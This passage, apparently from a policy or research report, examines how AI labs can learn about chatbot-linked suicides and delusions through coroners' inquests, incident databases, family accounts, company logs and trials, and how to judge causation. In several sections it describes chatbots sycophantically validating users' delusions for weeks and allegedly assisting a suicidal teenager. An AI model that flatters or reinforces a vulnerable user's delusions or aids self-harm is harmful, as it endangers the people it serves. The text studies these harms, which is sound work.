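Coroners have written to technology companies about other products. Rogers (2023) addressed the *Chloe Macdermott* report to Google, Amazon, Ofcom (the UK's communications regulator) and several government departments. The Barber report, which went to Google, is the closest precedent for a chatbot case because half of it concerns evidence. Gritt had used a power under the Online Safety Act 2023 that lets coroners obtain data about a dead child's online activity through Ofcom, but Google provided nothing. Gritt understood Google's position to be that the American company holding the data was outside the jurisdiction and that US law prohibited it from complying. The police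 could examine the boy's activity only because his parents happened to know his likely usernames and passwords.

Gritt took no view on the legal dispute, but he treated the obstacle itself as a danger, because investigations that fail for lack of evidence can't prevent later deaths. OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, and either could make Google's argument. The power may not apply to them anyway. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* called on the government to extend the Act to cover AI chatbots explicitly and to clarify which ones it already covered.

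### What changed after Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017, and her inquest ended nearly five years later. The coroner heard that 2,100 of the roughly 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months were about depression, self-harm or suicide. He concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. In October 2022 he sent a prevention of future deaths report to Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat, Twitter and the British government. His concerns included that the platforms did not check users' ages, that algorithms selected content for children, and that parents could not link their account to their child's.

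This report had a better chance than most of changing products. It followed a clear finding on causation and drew enormous press coverage, and executives from Meta and Pinterest had given evidence in person. Some of what the coroner wanted eventually happened. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act a year later, and in September 2024 Instagram introduced accounts for teenagers with stricter default settings and more parental supervision.

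The report probably deserves little of the credit, though. The Online Safety Bill was already before Parliament when the coroner wrote it, and by the time Instagram launched its teen accounts, dozens of American states were suing Meta over harm to children. Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm in February 2019, weeks after Molly's father spoke to the BBC and more than three years before the report.

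The inquest probably achieved more than the letter that followed it, because it put internal data and company witnesses in front of the public. Her father and other bereaved parents also campaigned for the power to obtain a dead child's data, which Gritt later tried to use against Google. On this precedent, a lab that waited for a coroner's report before fixing a product would be acting years late. A report may not force a fix at all, and if it did, it would probably do so by strengthening a campaign, bill or lawsuit already under way.

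### How many recipients reply, and what the reports show in bulk

Academic studies have often found no published reply to a large share of these reports. For years nobody could tell whether the recipient had ignored the coroner or an official had failed to upload the reply. In September 2024 the Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, tried to remove this ambiguity by announcing a public list of organisations that don't respond. She called it "a badge of dishonour", according to Hill Dickinson's *Avoiding the ‘badge of dishonour’*.

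The Chief Coroner's list, *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026), is now fairly short, with 26 entries for replies due in 2024 and three for those due in the six months to mid-June 2026. Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Thematic Review of Prevention of Future Deaths Reports*, collected 4,249 published reports from just over ten years, about 400 a year, so the 2024 entries are probably only a small share of that year's reports. The true rate of late replies is higher, because officials remove an entry once the reply arrives.

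No AI lab is on the list for failing to answer a report about a chatbot. Google isn't listed for the Barber report, which suggests it replied. Quora, the question-and-answer site, is still listed for failing to send a reply due in June 2024, and the coroner can do nothing further about it. A company can also reply without changing anything. Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports* (2026) notes that coroners are issuing more reports while their impact remains unclear, and no official has the job of checking whether recipients do what they promised.

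Finding patterns across coroners' reports by hand used to take months, partly because about 70% of the reports had no category label. Osian and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read their whole collection, from July 2013 to November 2023, and pick out suicides of people aged 18 or under. It found 72 in just over eight minutes. The Office for National Statistics had found 37 by hand, but its count started from 2015. GPT-4.1 found 62 over the comparable period.

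Three clinicians, who didn't know the model's answers, then judged 144 of the reports, half of which the model had selected. Their judgments matched the model's on 91% of them. This is good evidence that the model was right about most of the reports it selected, but weaker evidence about what it missed, because the clinicians checked only 72 of the more than 4,000 reports it rejected.

Only four of the 72 reports raised internet content and controls. That count is almost no evidence about chatbots, because the data stop a year after ChatGPT's launch and inquests take place long after deaths. The method is more useful than the result, because a lab could run the same kind of search on every new batch of reports and read each one that mentions a chatbot, whoever it is addressed to.

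### The United States and Canada

Most of the known chatbot cases are American, and the United States has no close equivalent. American medical examiners and coroners certify the cause of death and its manner, such as accident or suicide, but they rarely make recommendations, and companies have no general duty to respond to any. Many states have teams that review children's deaths and do recommend changes, but they tend to work in confidence and publish findings about groups of deaths rather than individual ones. Labs therefore have to rely far more on lawsuits to learn what happened in American cases.

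Canada is closer to the English model. In British Columbia, an inquest jury can make recommendations but can't find fault or compel anyone to act. A jury examining the Tumbler Ridge shooting could address recommendations to OpenAI if the inquest's scope included how the company handled the shooter's account. The families are more likely to get internal records through litigation. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reported 30 new suits over the shooting.

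### What a lab should do with an inquest

A lab that learns of an inquest involving its chatbot should send someone to listen, or ask the coroner for the recording, because press accounts leave out most of the evidence. From the hearing and any report, it should extract:

- the date and time of each conversation, which identify the model version and the classifier scores to retrieve
- what witnesses said the safeguards did, for comparison with the log
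- what the family, school and health services knew, including anything that points away from the chatbot
- the coroner's exact words, with formal findings kept apart from remarks and from journalists' paraphrases
- any evidence the coroner wanted and couldn't get.

If the last item includes the lab's own data, the lab should offer it as far as the law allows. It would help to settle beforehand whether the lab can give a coroner a dead user's conversations, and whose consent it needs.

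An executive with the authority to change the product or hold back a release should be responsible for the reply. Lawyers should check the draft, but they shouldn't decide what the company will fix. The judiciary's guidance tells coroners to look for someone senior enough to act, which is hard to do from outside the company. Gritt, for example, wrote to the managing director of Google UK & Ireland about data that an American company held. A lab could solve this by publishing a named contact for coroners. It also needs a system for tracking reports, and the National Health Service has one worth copying. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, NHS England logs each report, codes it by its main issue so that new themes stand out, and has a designated lead in every region who contributes to the reply.

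In the official template, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Responses to a Report to Prevent Future Death* (2026), the recipient restates the coroner's concerns, then gives the action taken and any further action proposed. A lab could fill in every box with the sort of statement OpenAI made about Luca Walker. For each concern, an adequate reply would state what the logs showed, whether the current model still fails in the same way, what the lab has changed, and how much the change helped in testing. It would also give dates for the remaining work and say what the lab has decided not to fix and why. It should leave out how the user got round the safeguard. The Chief Coroner redacts such details, but members of the public can ask the coroner's office for the original.

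A lab can write such a reply even if the coroner issues no report. Wilkinson voiced his concern in open court, and OpenAI could have published a specific answer within 56 days.

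## Counting cases from databases, user reports and company logs

Lawsuits and inquests can show in detail what happened to one person, but not how common such cases are or whether they became rarer after a lab changed its model. Answering those questions requires counting cases, and the available sources are news coverage collected in public databases, accounts that users and families volunteer, and the conversation logs that companies hold.

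### How the databases collect and label cases

Human editors run the AI Incident Database. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". A general warning that chatbots could hurt someone is an "issue", because it doesn't describe an event. Editors attach the news reports about an event to a single entry, and the database's editing guide tells them to stop and check when the event may already have one. They can also file a case as a "variant" of an earlier one if the failure is substantially the same. This keeps the workload manageable, but anyone who counts incidents could undercount deaths, because a series of similar deaths could appear as one incident with many variants.

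Reports and incidents are also easy to confuse. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put the database at over 750 incidents, backed by more than 3,000 reports. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). There are roughly four reports per incident on average, so citing the wrong total gives a figure about four times too high or too low.

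The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the intergovernmental OECD, uses software instead of editors to group news stories into events and label them by kind of harm, severity and sector. The OECD says the system scans 150,000 news sources and takes in more than a million stories a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* distinguishes incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. A near miss would count as a hazard, but so would many vaguer dangers.

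Automation lets the monitor cover far more news than a few editors could read, but makes it less accurate. The entry that credited Luca Cella Walker's inquest with a finding about ChatGPT came from this monitor. Software can also label the hand-edited AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort the database's cases by type of risk. Labels like these are good for finding cases to read, but they are a weak basis for statistics until someone has checked a sample by hand.

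### How 77 matches became three cases

Mengesha and colleagues also ran their self-harm search on the OECD monitor, limited to American cases, and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Someone looking only at those counts could have reported a nearly tenfold rise.

Many of the matches were repeats. A single death can make the news when it happens, when the family sues and when the company responds, and the software may treat each round of coverage as a new event. Other matches were composite stories about chatbots' general tendency to respond badly to suicidal users. After the researchers removed the composites and merged the duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

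A rise from one case to three is weak evidence of a trend, since one more case in 2024 would have halved the increase. The two years also may not be comparable. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a method that the monitor used until November 2024, so part of the increase could come from the new method unless the OECD reprocessed its older news.

Composite stories distort counts of people even more. In the AI Incident Database, the same search gave an estimated two instances of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, including OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. This method makes harm appear to rise sharply when a company publishes an honest estimate, and it makes companies look safe if they publish nothing.

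The cleaned count is almost certainly too low, since eight of the suits against OpenAI were already public by November 2025. Many other cases never reach the news. A family may not know that their son was talking to a chatbot, or may know and tell nobody. Someone who loses a job and a marriage during a delusion, then recovers, has usually done nothing a newspaper would report. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harm. The databases are still useful for learning what can go wrong, and the number of separate cases they record is a minimum for the true number.

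### 1,331 incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of material to study harm to children. They assembled 1,331 publicly reported incidents: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The incidents involve all kinds of AI, including a driverless taxi that failed to stop for a school bus. After a pilot, two researchers independently labelled each incident with the harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and the one failure most directly involved, and settled disagreements by discussion.

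The largest group of harms, with 475 incidents, concerned children's dignity and how AI depicts them. Sexualised depictions made up 316 of these. Another 409 incidents were psychological, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The researchers attributed 779 incidents, well over half, to how people and organisations deployed or governed a system, 297 to misuse, and only 196 to the behaviour of the model itself. They conclude that a model can pass every standard test of its behaviour and still cause severe harm once someone puts it in a school or a companion app.

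These data can't establish that, though it may well be true. The researchers collected no benchmark scores and did not record which company had made each system, so they can't show that any of the systems had passed any test. The low count for model failures also depends on how they sorted the cases. They filed the death of Sewell Setzer, the boy at the centre of the Garcia lawsuit, under overreliance or misleading human-like design, which belongs to the deployment group. An engineer could reasonably call months of chatbot replies model behaviour. The researchers call their findings about failures provisional because the two labellers' agreement scored 0.67, and firm conclusions conventionally need more than 0.80.

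The researchers excluded duplicates but warn that the repositories may record related events separately. Given how much the 77 matches shrank, the total of 1,331 is probably well above the number of distinct events.

Their best argument about benchmarks is that a chatbot can make a child dependent on it over several weeks without any single reply failing a safety test. That argument doesn't depend on what share of incidents turns out to involve the model, so a lab can take it seriously before the share is known.

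### 185 accounts from users and families

People who have been harmed can describe events that no journalist covered. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed accounts submitted through an online form to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. The group removed names and contact details before sharing the accounts. The researchers excluded empty responses, duplicates and those with very little detail, which left 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third rater settled disagreements.

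They judged that 102 of the 185 accounts clearly described delusional beliefs. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious, which appeared in 47 of those 102 accounts. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102. Of all 185 accounts, more than half mentioned social isolation and about a sixth mentioned losing a job. Four relatives or friends described a suicide.

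None of these percentages applies to chatbot users in general. The sample consists of people who believed that a chatbot had done harm, found a support group and filled in its form. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records or chat logs. The raters also disagreed quite often. Before the third rater stepped in, they agreed in 71% of accounts on whether delusions were present. The researchers describe their work as early signal detection and don't treat it as evidence of how common the harm is or what caused it.

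The form probably shaped some of the results. It asked relatives directly whether the person had withdrawn from other people and whether the person had said the AI was alive or conscious, and unsurprisingly both came up often. It did not ask relatives what the chatbot had said, so raters could record validation from their accounts only if someone had volunteered it. The 50 cases of validation may therefore be an undercount.

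The dates may be more useful to a lab. Of the 86 accounts that gave a time of onset, most placed it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that a GPT-4o update had made ChatGPT excessively sycophantic, and it also let the chatbot draw on past conversations. These changes could explain the cluster, but so could growing use, or the fact that the form opened in August, when troubles from that spring and summer were fresh in people's memories. OpenAI could look for the same cluster in its logs and test each explanation there without much difficulty.

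### What OpenAI counted in its logs

Only a company can compare the number of troubled conversations with the number of all conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how common three kinds of distress were. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* converted the first estimate into a number of people, using the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman had announced that month. The same calculation works for the other two estimates.

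| Possible sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. The company called the results initial and warned that they might change significantly, because the signs are so rare that small differences in measurement have a large effect on the estimates.

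The rows can't be added together because some users show more than one sign. The two percentage columns also don't always measure the same thing. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. If different people are in crisis each week, the number affected over a year could be many times the weekly figure.

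These figures also count people who may be in danger, not incidents. The estimate of 560,000 covers anyone whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, including people who think they are well, though Windows Central described them as users turning to ChatGPT for help with their mental health. The user shares don't separate people who received a good reply from those who received a terrible one, and the log usually ends when the person stops writing, so the company may never learn what happened next.

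A company also finds only what it decides to look for. D'Rosario (2025), in *AI's Next Safety Test*, points out that OpenAI published nothing on users living with domestic violence or coercive control, who can be in danger if an abuser reads a saved conversation. A classifier built to detect suicidal intent would miss most of these users.

### Why an accurate classifier can give a bad count

A footnote in OpenAI's post compares the company's task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

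Suppose that 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are at risk, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12% of its 11,335 flags would be right. A lab that used the raw number of flags as its count of people at risk would report more than seven times the true number, even though the classifier had missed 150 of them.

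The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the share of real cases caught:

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct | Raw count compared with the true 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 7.6 times |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% | 1.6 times |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% | slightly too low |

A lab that knows its error rates can correct the count by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of users flagged, then dividing the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the first row, 1.1335% minus 1% is 0.1335%, and dividing that by 89% gives the true figure of 0.15%.

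The correction is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the lab believes the rate is 1% when it is really 1.1%, its corrected estimate would be 0.26% instead of 0.15%. If the real rate were 0.9%, the estimate would be 0.04%. So if the classifier's false-alarm rate drifted from 1.1% to 0.9% between two annual reports, risk would appear to fall by 85% even though nothing had changed for users.

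OpenAI's post doesn't give any error rates, and the ones used here are not the company's. If 0.15% is a raw count of flagged users, OpenAI's false-alarm rate must be below 0.15%, because false alarms alone would otherwise exceed the total. If it is a corrected figure, its reliability depends on a correction that outsiders can't inspect. Either way, the estimate is reasonable for judging the problem's order of magnitude but too unreliable to show whether it grew by a fifth.

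False alarms are fairly easy to measure, because reviewers can read a sample of flagged conversations, but missed cases are much harder. In the example, the 150 people whom the classifier missed are among 988,665 unflagged users, or about one in 6,600. Reviewers who read the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would expect to find one or two missed cases, and would intrude on the privacy of thousands of other people. Labs would do better to concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold, and to test the classifier on cases they already know about from other sources.

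### What else companies have published

OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day and fewer than 2% use it for over three hours straight. The story includes no figure for self-harm. The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but the harms in the lawsuits mostly follow very heavy use, and 2% of several million teenagers would be a lot of people.

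OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or stopped within five minutes. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many chats would end within five minutes anyway. The company could show the reminder later to some teenagers than to others and publish the difference.

On the same day, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that no alert arrived after its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The test included too few accounts to estimate how often alerts fail. But if the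 alert system also supplies OpenAI's counts, those counts may leave out conversations that trigger no alert.

An earlier OpenAI study, published in September 2025, classified about 2% of ChatGPT messages as concerning relationships or personal reflection. Gizmodo contrasted its findings with research in which about half of adult users had turned to a chatbot for psychological support in the past year. Both can be true because the first figure is a share of messages and the second is a share of users. Someone who asked for support once in a year of other requests would be included in the half but add very little to the 2%. The OpenAI study also excluded everyone under 18.

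Anthropic has published the closest equivalents. In June 2025 it reported that 2.9% of Claude conversations involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. In January 2026 its researchers estimated, from about 1.5 million conversations, that roughly one in 1,300 (about 0.08%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. The similarity to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania is a coincidence, because Anthropic counted conversations and judged what the exchange might do to the user, whereas OpenAI counted people and looked for symptoms. Anthropic's regular Economic Index, which *What ChatGPT Users Want* mentions as comparable research, covers general consumer and business use, not distress.

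Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, Google had released no figure for Gemini comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%. For Character.AI, even the number of users is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues cite 45 million a month for 2025, while The Decoder gave 20 million for the middle of that year, so the user count alone could make any rate per user wrong by a factor of two. Applying OpenAI's rates to Character.AI or to Meta's assistant would be guesswork, because the rates depend on who uses a product and what they use it for.

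### Putting the three sources together

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate from public sources how often chatbots fail suicidal users. They used ChatGPT's user numbers, its market share and the share of its users who are American to estimate that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of those users had a relevant conversation each week, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then applied failure rates that fell from 60% to 8% by late 2025 as the models changed, based on OpenAI's figures. They arrived at about 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

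On these figures, the number of failures rose by two-thirds while the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that each conversation is safer but more people are having them. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 59% chance that this label was right and a 10% chance that both the number and the rate of failures were rising. In the remaining cases, the data were inconclusive.

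The totals are probably far too high. OpenAI measured its failure rates on conversations it had chosen because models tend to fail on them, and it warns in its post that these conversations are not representative of ordinary traffic. The researchers also applied the 0.15%, a single snapshot, to every month and every company. The approach is still worth copying because it separates the number of people exposed from the failure rate, and a lab can replace nearly all of the assumptions with its own data.

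The lab should begin with a question as narrow as the one Mengesha and colleagues asked, specifying the users, kind of conversation, failure and period. It should count by model version as well as by calendar year, because the effect of a bad update that lasts a week could easily go unnoticed in an annual total. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike that reverses within a period.

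The lab can then use outside cases to test how well its classifier finds harm in the logs. For every death or breakdown that it learns of from a lawsuit, inquest, database or family, the lab should find the conversations and check whether the classifier flagged them. If the classifier flagged 12 out of 20 cases, the lab should not assume that it catches 90%. Even 60% may be too high, because cases that reach a court tend to be extreme and are probably easier to detect. The outside sources also include the outcome, which is missing from the logs.

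User reports are most useful for finding what the lab forgot to measure. If relatives keep reporting that users believe the chatbot is conscious, and no classifier looks for this belief, the lab should build one and run it on both past and new conversations. To do this, the lab needs a form that lets people link a report to the relevant chat account, if they consent. The case descriptions in Morrin and colleagues' study have no identifiers, which protects the people described but means that nobody can tell whether the four suicides are also among the lawsuits.

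Linked reports would let a lab roughly estimate how many cases nobody has reported. If a lab has 40 confirmed cases from families and 30 from the press, with ten on both lists, the press found a quarter of the families' cases. If it also found a quarter of all cases, the total is about 120. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the lists are independent, which they rarely are, since a family that contacts a company is also more likely to contact a journalist. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, but 120 would still be a better guess than 60, the number of distinct cases on the two lists.

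Labs should publish their classifier's error rates and the number of conversations that people checked by hand alongside any figures. OpenAI has warned that its future figures may not be comparable with those of October 2025. When a lab changes a definition, it should therefore run its old and new classifiers on the same month of conversations and publish both results. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a lower number reflects a safer product or a narrower definition.

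## Judging whether the chatbot contributed

A lab could count its troubled users perfectly and still not know how many of them its chatbot had harmed. Someone who dies after months of talking to ChatGPT may have died because of those conversations, in spite of them, or for unrelated reasons.

### Why deaths among users prove little

The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, and ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026. If the product had no effect on anyone and its users died by suicide at the worldwide rate, the expected number of deaths would be:

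900,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 a year

That is more than 1,500 deaths a week, and nearly all of those people would have used ChatGPT within days of dying, because they used it every week. Many might have told it about their distress, since OpenAI's estimate implies that more than a million people a week show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent. So a death soon after a conversation is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, even if the conversation was about suicide.

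This calculation gives only an order of magnitude. The worldwide suicide rate covers young children, who almost never die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT, and old people, who have high rates in many countries but use chatbots less. Rates also differ more than tenfold between countries, and the American rate is about 14 per 100,000. If lonely or ill people are more likely to use chatbots, the expected number is higher.

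The same arithmetic can't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause about 810 deaths a year, far too few to notice in such a rough total. It could even prevent more deaths than it caused, which would be good overall but wouldn't address the complaint of a family whose child it had harmed.

### Evidence that can tell the difference

Evidence is useful if it would be much more common when the chatbot contributed than when it didn't. Transcripts are the best place to look for it. Millions of people tell a chatbot they are unhappy, but far fewer get instructions they then follow, or replies that discourage them from telling a parent.

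Timing helps too, especially with delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes a typical course in which everyday use gradually drifts into the chatbot affirming and amplifying unusual beliefs. The chatbot is more likely to have contributed if the belief first appears in its replies, and less likely if the log opens with a complete delusion. But psychosis often develops gradually without a chatbot, and the article uses the term "AI-associated" because nobody has yet established a causal relationship.

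Only a lab can make full use of product changes to judge whether its chatbot contributed. The cluster of cases that Morrin and colleagues found in mid-2025 is suggestive, but many things changed that year. A lab could instead give an update to some users a week before others. If delusional conversations rise in the first group, then in the second, and fall in both when the lab withdraws the update, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

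Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure influence within conversations. They obtained 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and had a language model label each message that endorsed a delusion. They fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds of further ones, by an amount that fades with each turn. In this model, the user and the chatbot can each influence the other's later messages as well as their own.

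When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs significantly worse. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, whose effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. The largest average effect was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, and it roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply.

This is decent evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo what deluded users tell them, but it doesn't prove causation, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested whether the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's next ones, and something outside the chat, such as a week without sleep, could affect both. The labelling model also read the three preceding messages, so a delusional chatbot reply may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

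A controlled experiment that reinforced people's delusions would be unethical. *AI Psychosis* (2026) instead used simulated users, built from the posting histories of Reddit users, and had them talk to chatbots. Delusion-related language increased most on themes such as doubting reality and compulsive reasoning. The method is useful for comparing chatbots, but simulated users don't hold beliefs or lose sleep, so it can't directly show harm to people.

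### A grading scale from drug safety

Drug-safety assessors face the same problem whenever a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. Many use a scale from the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala, which grades each case by its timing, by other possible explanations, and by what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug. A version for chatbots might look like this:

| Grade | Timing | Other explanations | After use stopped or the product changed |
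|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Harm closely followed particular replies | None is plausible | Harm eased, and came back with renewed use |
| Probable | Harm followed use | Unlikely to account for it | Harm eased |
| Possible | Harm followed use | Could account for it just as well | Unknown or unclear |
| Unlikely | Harm began before use, or long after it | Account for it well | No change |

If the log is missing, the assessor should not give a grade. After a death, there is nothing to observe for the last column, so under a strict reading almost every suicide would be graded "possible" or lower. It seems reasonable to use the transcript instead when it shows the person acting on something the chatbot supplied or urged.

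A person with years of suicidal thoughts might ask a chatbot for information about methods, receive it, and die soon afterwards. The timing fits, but the existing crisis could explain the death, so the grade is "possible". It would rise to "probable" if the log showed that the person was undecided and the chatbot argued against calling a friend. It would fall to "unlikely" if the person never used the information. Making methods harder to access is one of the better-supported ways of preventing suicide, so a lab's objection that the information was available elsewhere is weaker than it sounds.

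Another case might involve a person with no known psychiatric history who starts with ordinary questions and comes to believe they have made a world-changing discovery, while the chatbot agrees for weeks. This case also starts at "possible". It becomes "probable" if doctors have looked for other causes, such as drugs or bipolar disorder, and found none, and if the belief faded once the person stopped using the chatbot. The lack of a psychiatric history is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody has a history of psychosis before a first episode. Heavy use is also ambiguous, since someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and write all night. The chat log can help by showing whether the long nights began before or after the chatbot started agreeing.

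### The dispute in court

A US civil jury generally has to decide whether causation is more likely than not, which is close to "probable" on this scale. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims, and that the outcomes will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

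Adam Raine's parents allege defective design and failure to warn in their *First Amended Complaint*, each under both strict liability and negligence. Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases detail the alleged defects in the motion attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's order. They say OpenAI fostered dependency through sycophancy, human-like displays of empathy, constant availability, replies that kept conversations going, and a memory that stored intimate details.

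On this theory the harm was foreseeable, because a company that designs a product to win people's trust should expect some of them to rely on it in a crisis. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for Allan Brooks, goes further and alleges that OpenAI knew its design would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis. It describes Brooks as having had no earlier mental illness. Proving what the company knew would probably require internal documents, whereas foreseeability depends more on what a reasonable company would have expected.

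OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's answer makes three points about his chats:

- He told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it.
- ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him.

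TechSpot reported that OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product, citing terms that prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are OpenAI's best argument about causation because they offer another explanation for his death. But they don't settle the matter, since a California plaintiff usually has to show only that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, and a person already at risk may be easier to influence. The 100 referrals are harder to interpret. They would help OpenAI a great deal if ChatGPT had also refused to assist with Adam's plans, but the family alleges that it did assist, and each referral suggests that the product had detected signs of danger. The terms of service argument is relevant to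 fault but has little bearing on cause, because ChatGPT can still give a harmful answer to a question the terms forbid.

### What the trials have found

Trials can show how chatbots affect people on average, which a single log cannot show. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

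Participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness could have caused the extra use rather than resulted from it. The differences between the randomised conditions were tiny. Compared with a free choice of topic, personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 points on a four-point scale and lowered emotional dependence by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion paper, lists these comparisons among the questions the team registered in advance, which makes them more trustworthy than patterns found afterwards.

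On average, participants became slightly less lonely, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the change could be seasonal. They used the chatbot for an average of only about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

A later British experiment tested the effect of the chatbot's manner more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, for a short conversation every weekday over four weeks.

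The warmer versions increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 compared with the colder ones. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, whose manner was close to that of typical 2025 models. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a sign of dependency, though four weeks of ratings are far from enough to diagnose it.

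Neither trial could have detected the rare, severe harms that lead to lawsuits. Even if none of the 2,028 British participants had suffered a breakdown, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as one in 700, which would be more than a million people at ChatGPT's scale.

Researchers can look for slower harm by observing people for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being later on, through less contact with other people. Following people over time shows which change came first, but a separate event, such as a divorce, could still lead to more chatbot use, fewer friends and lower well-being.

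### People whom chatbots help

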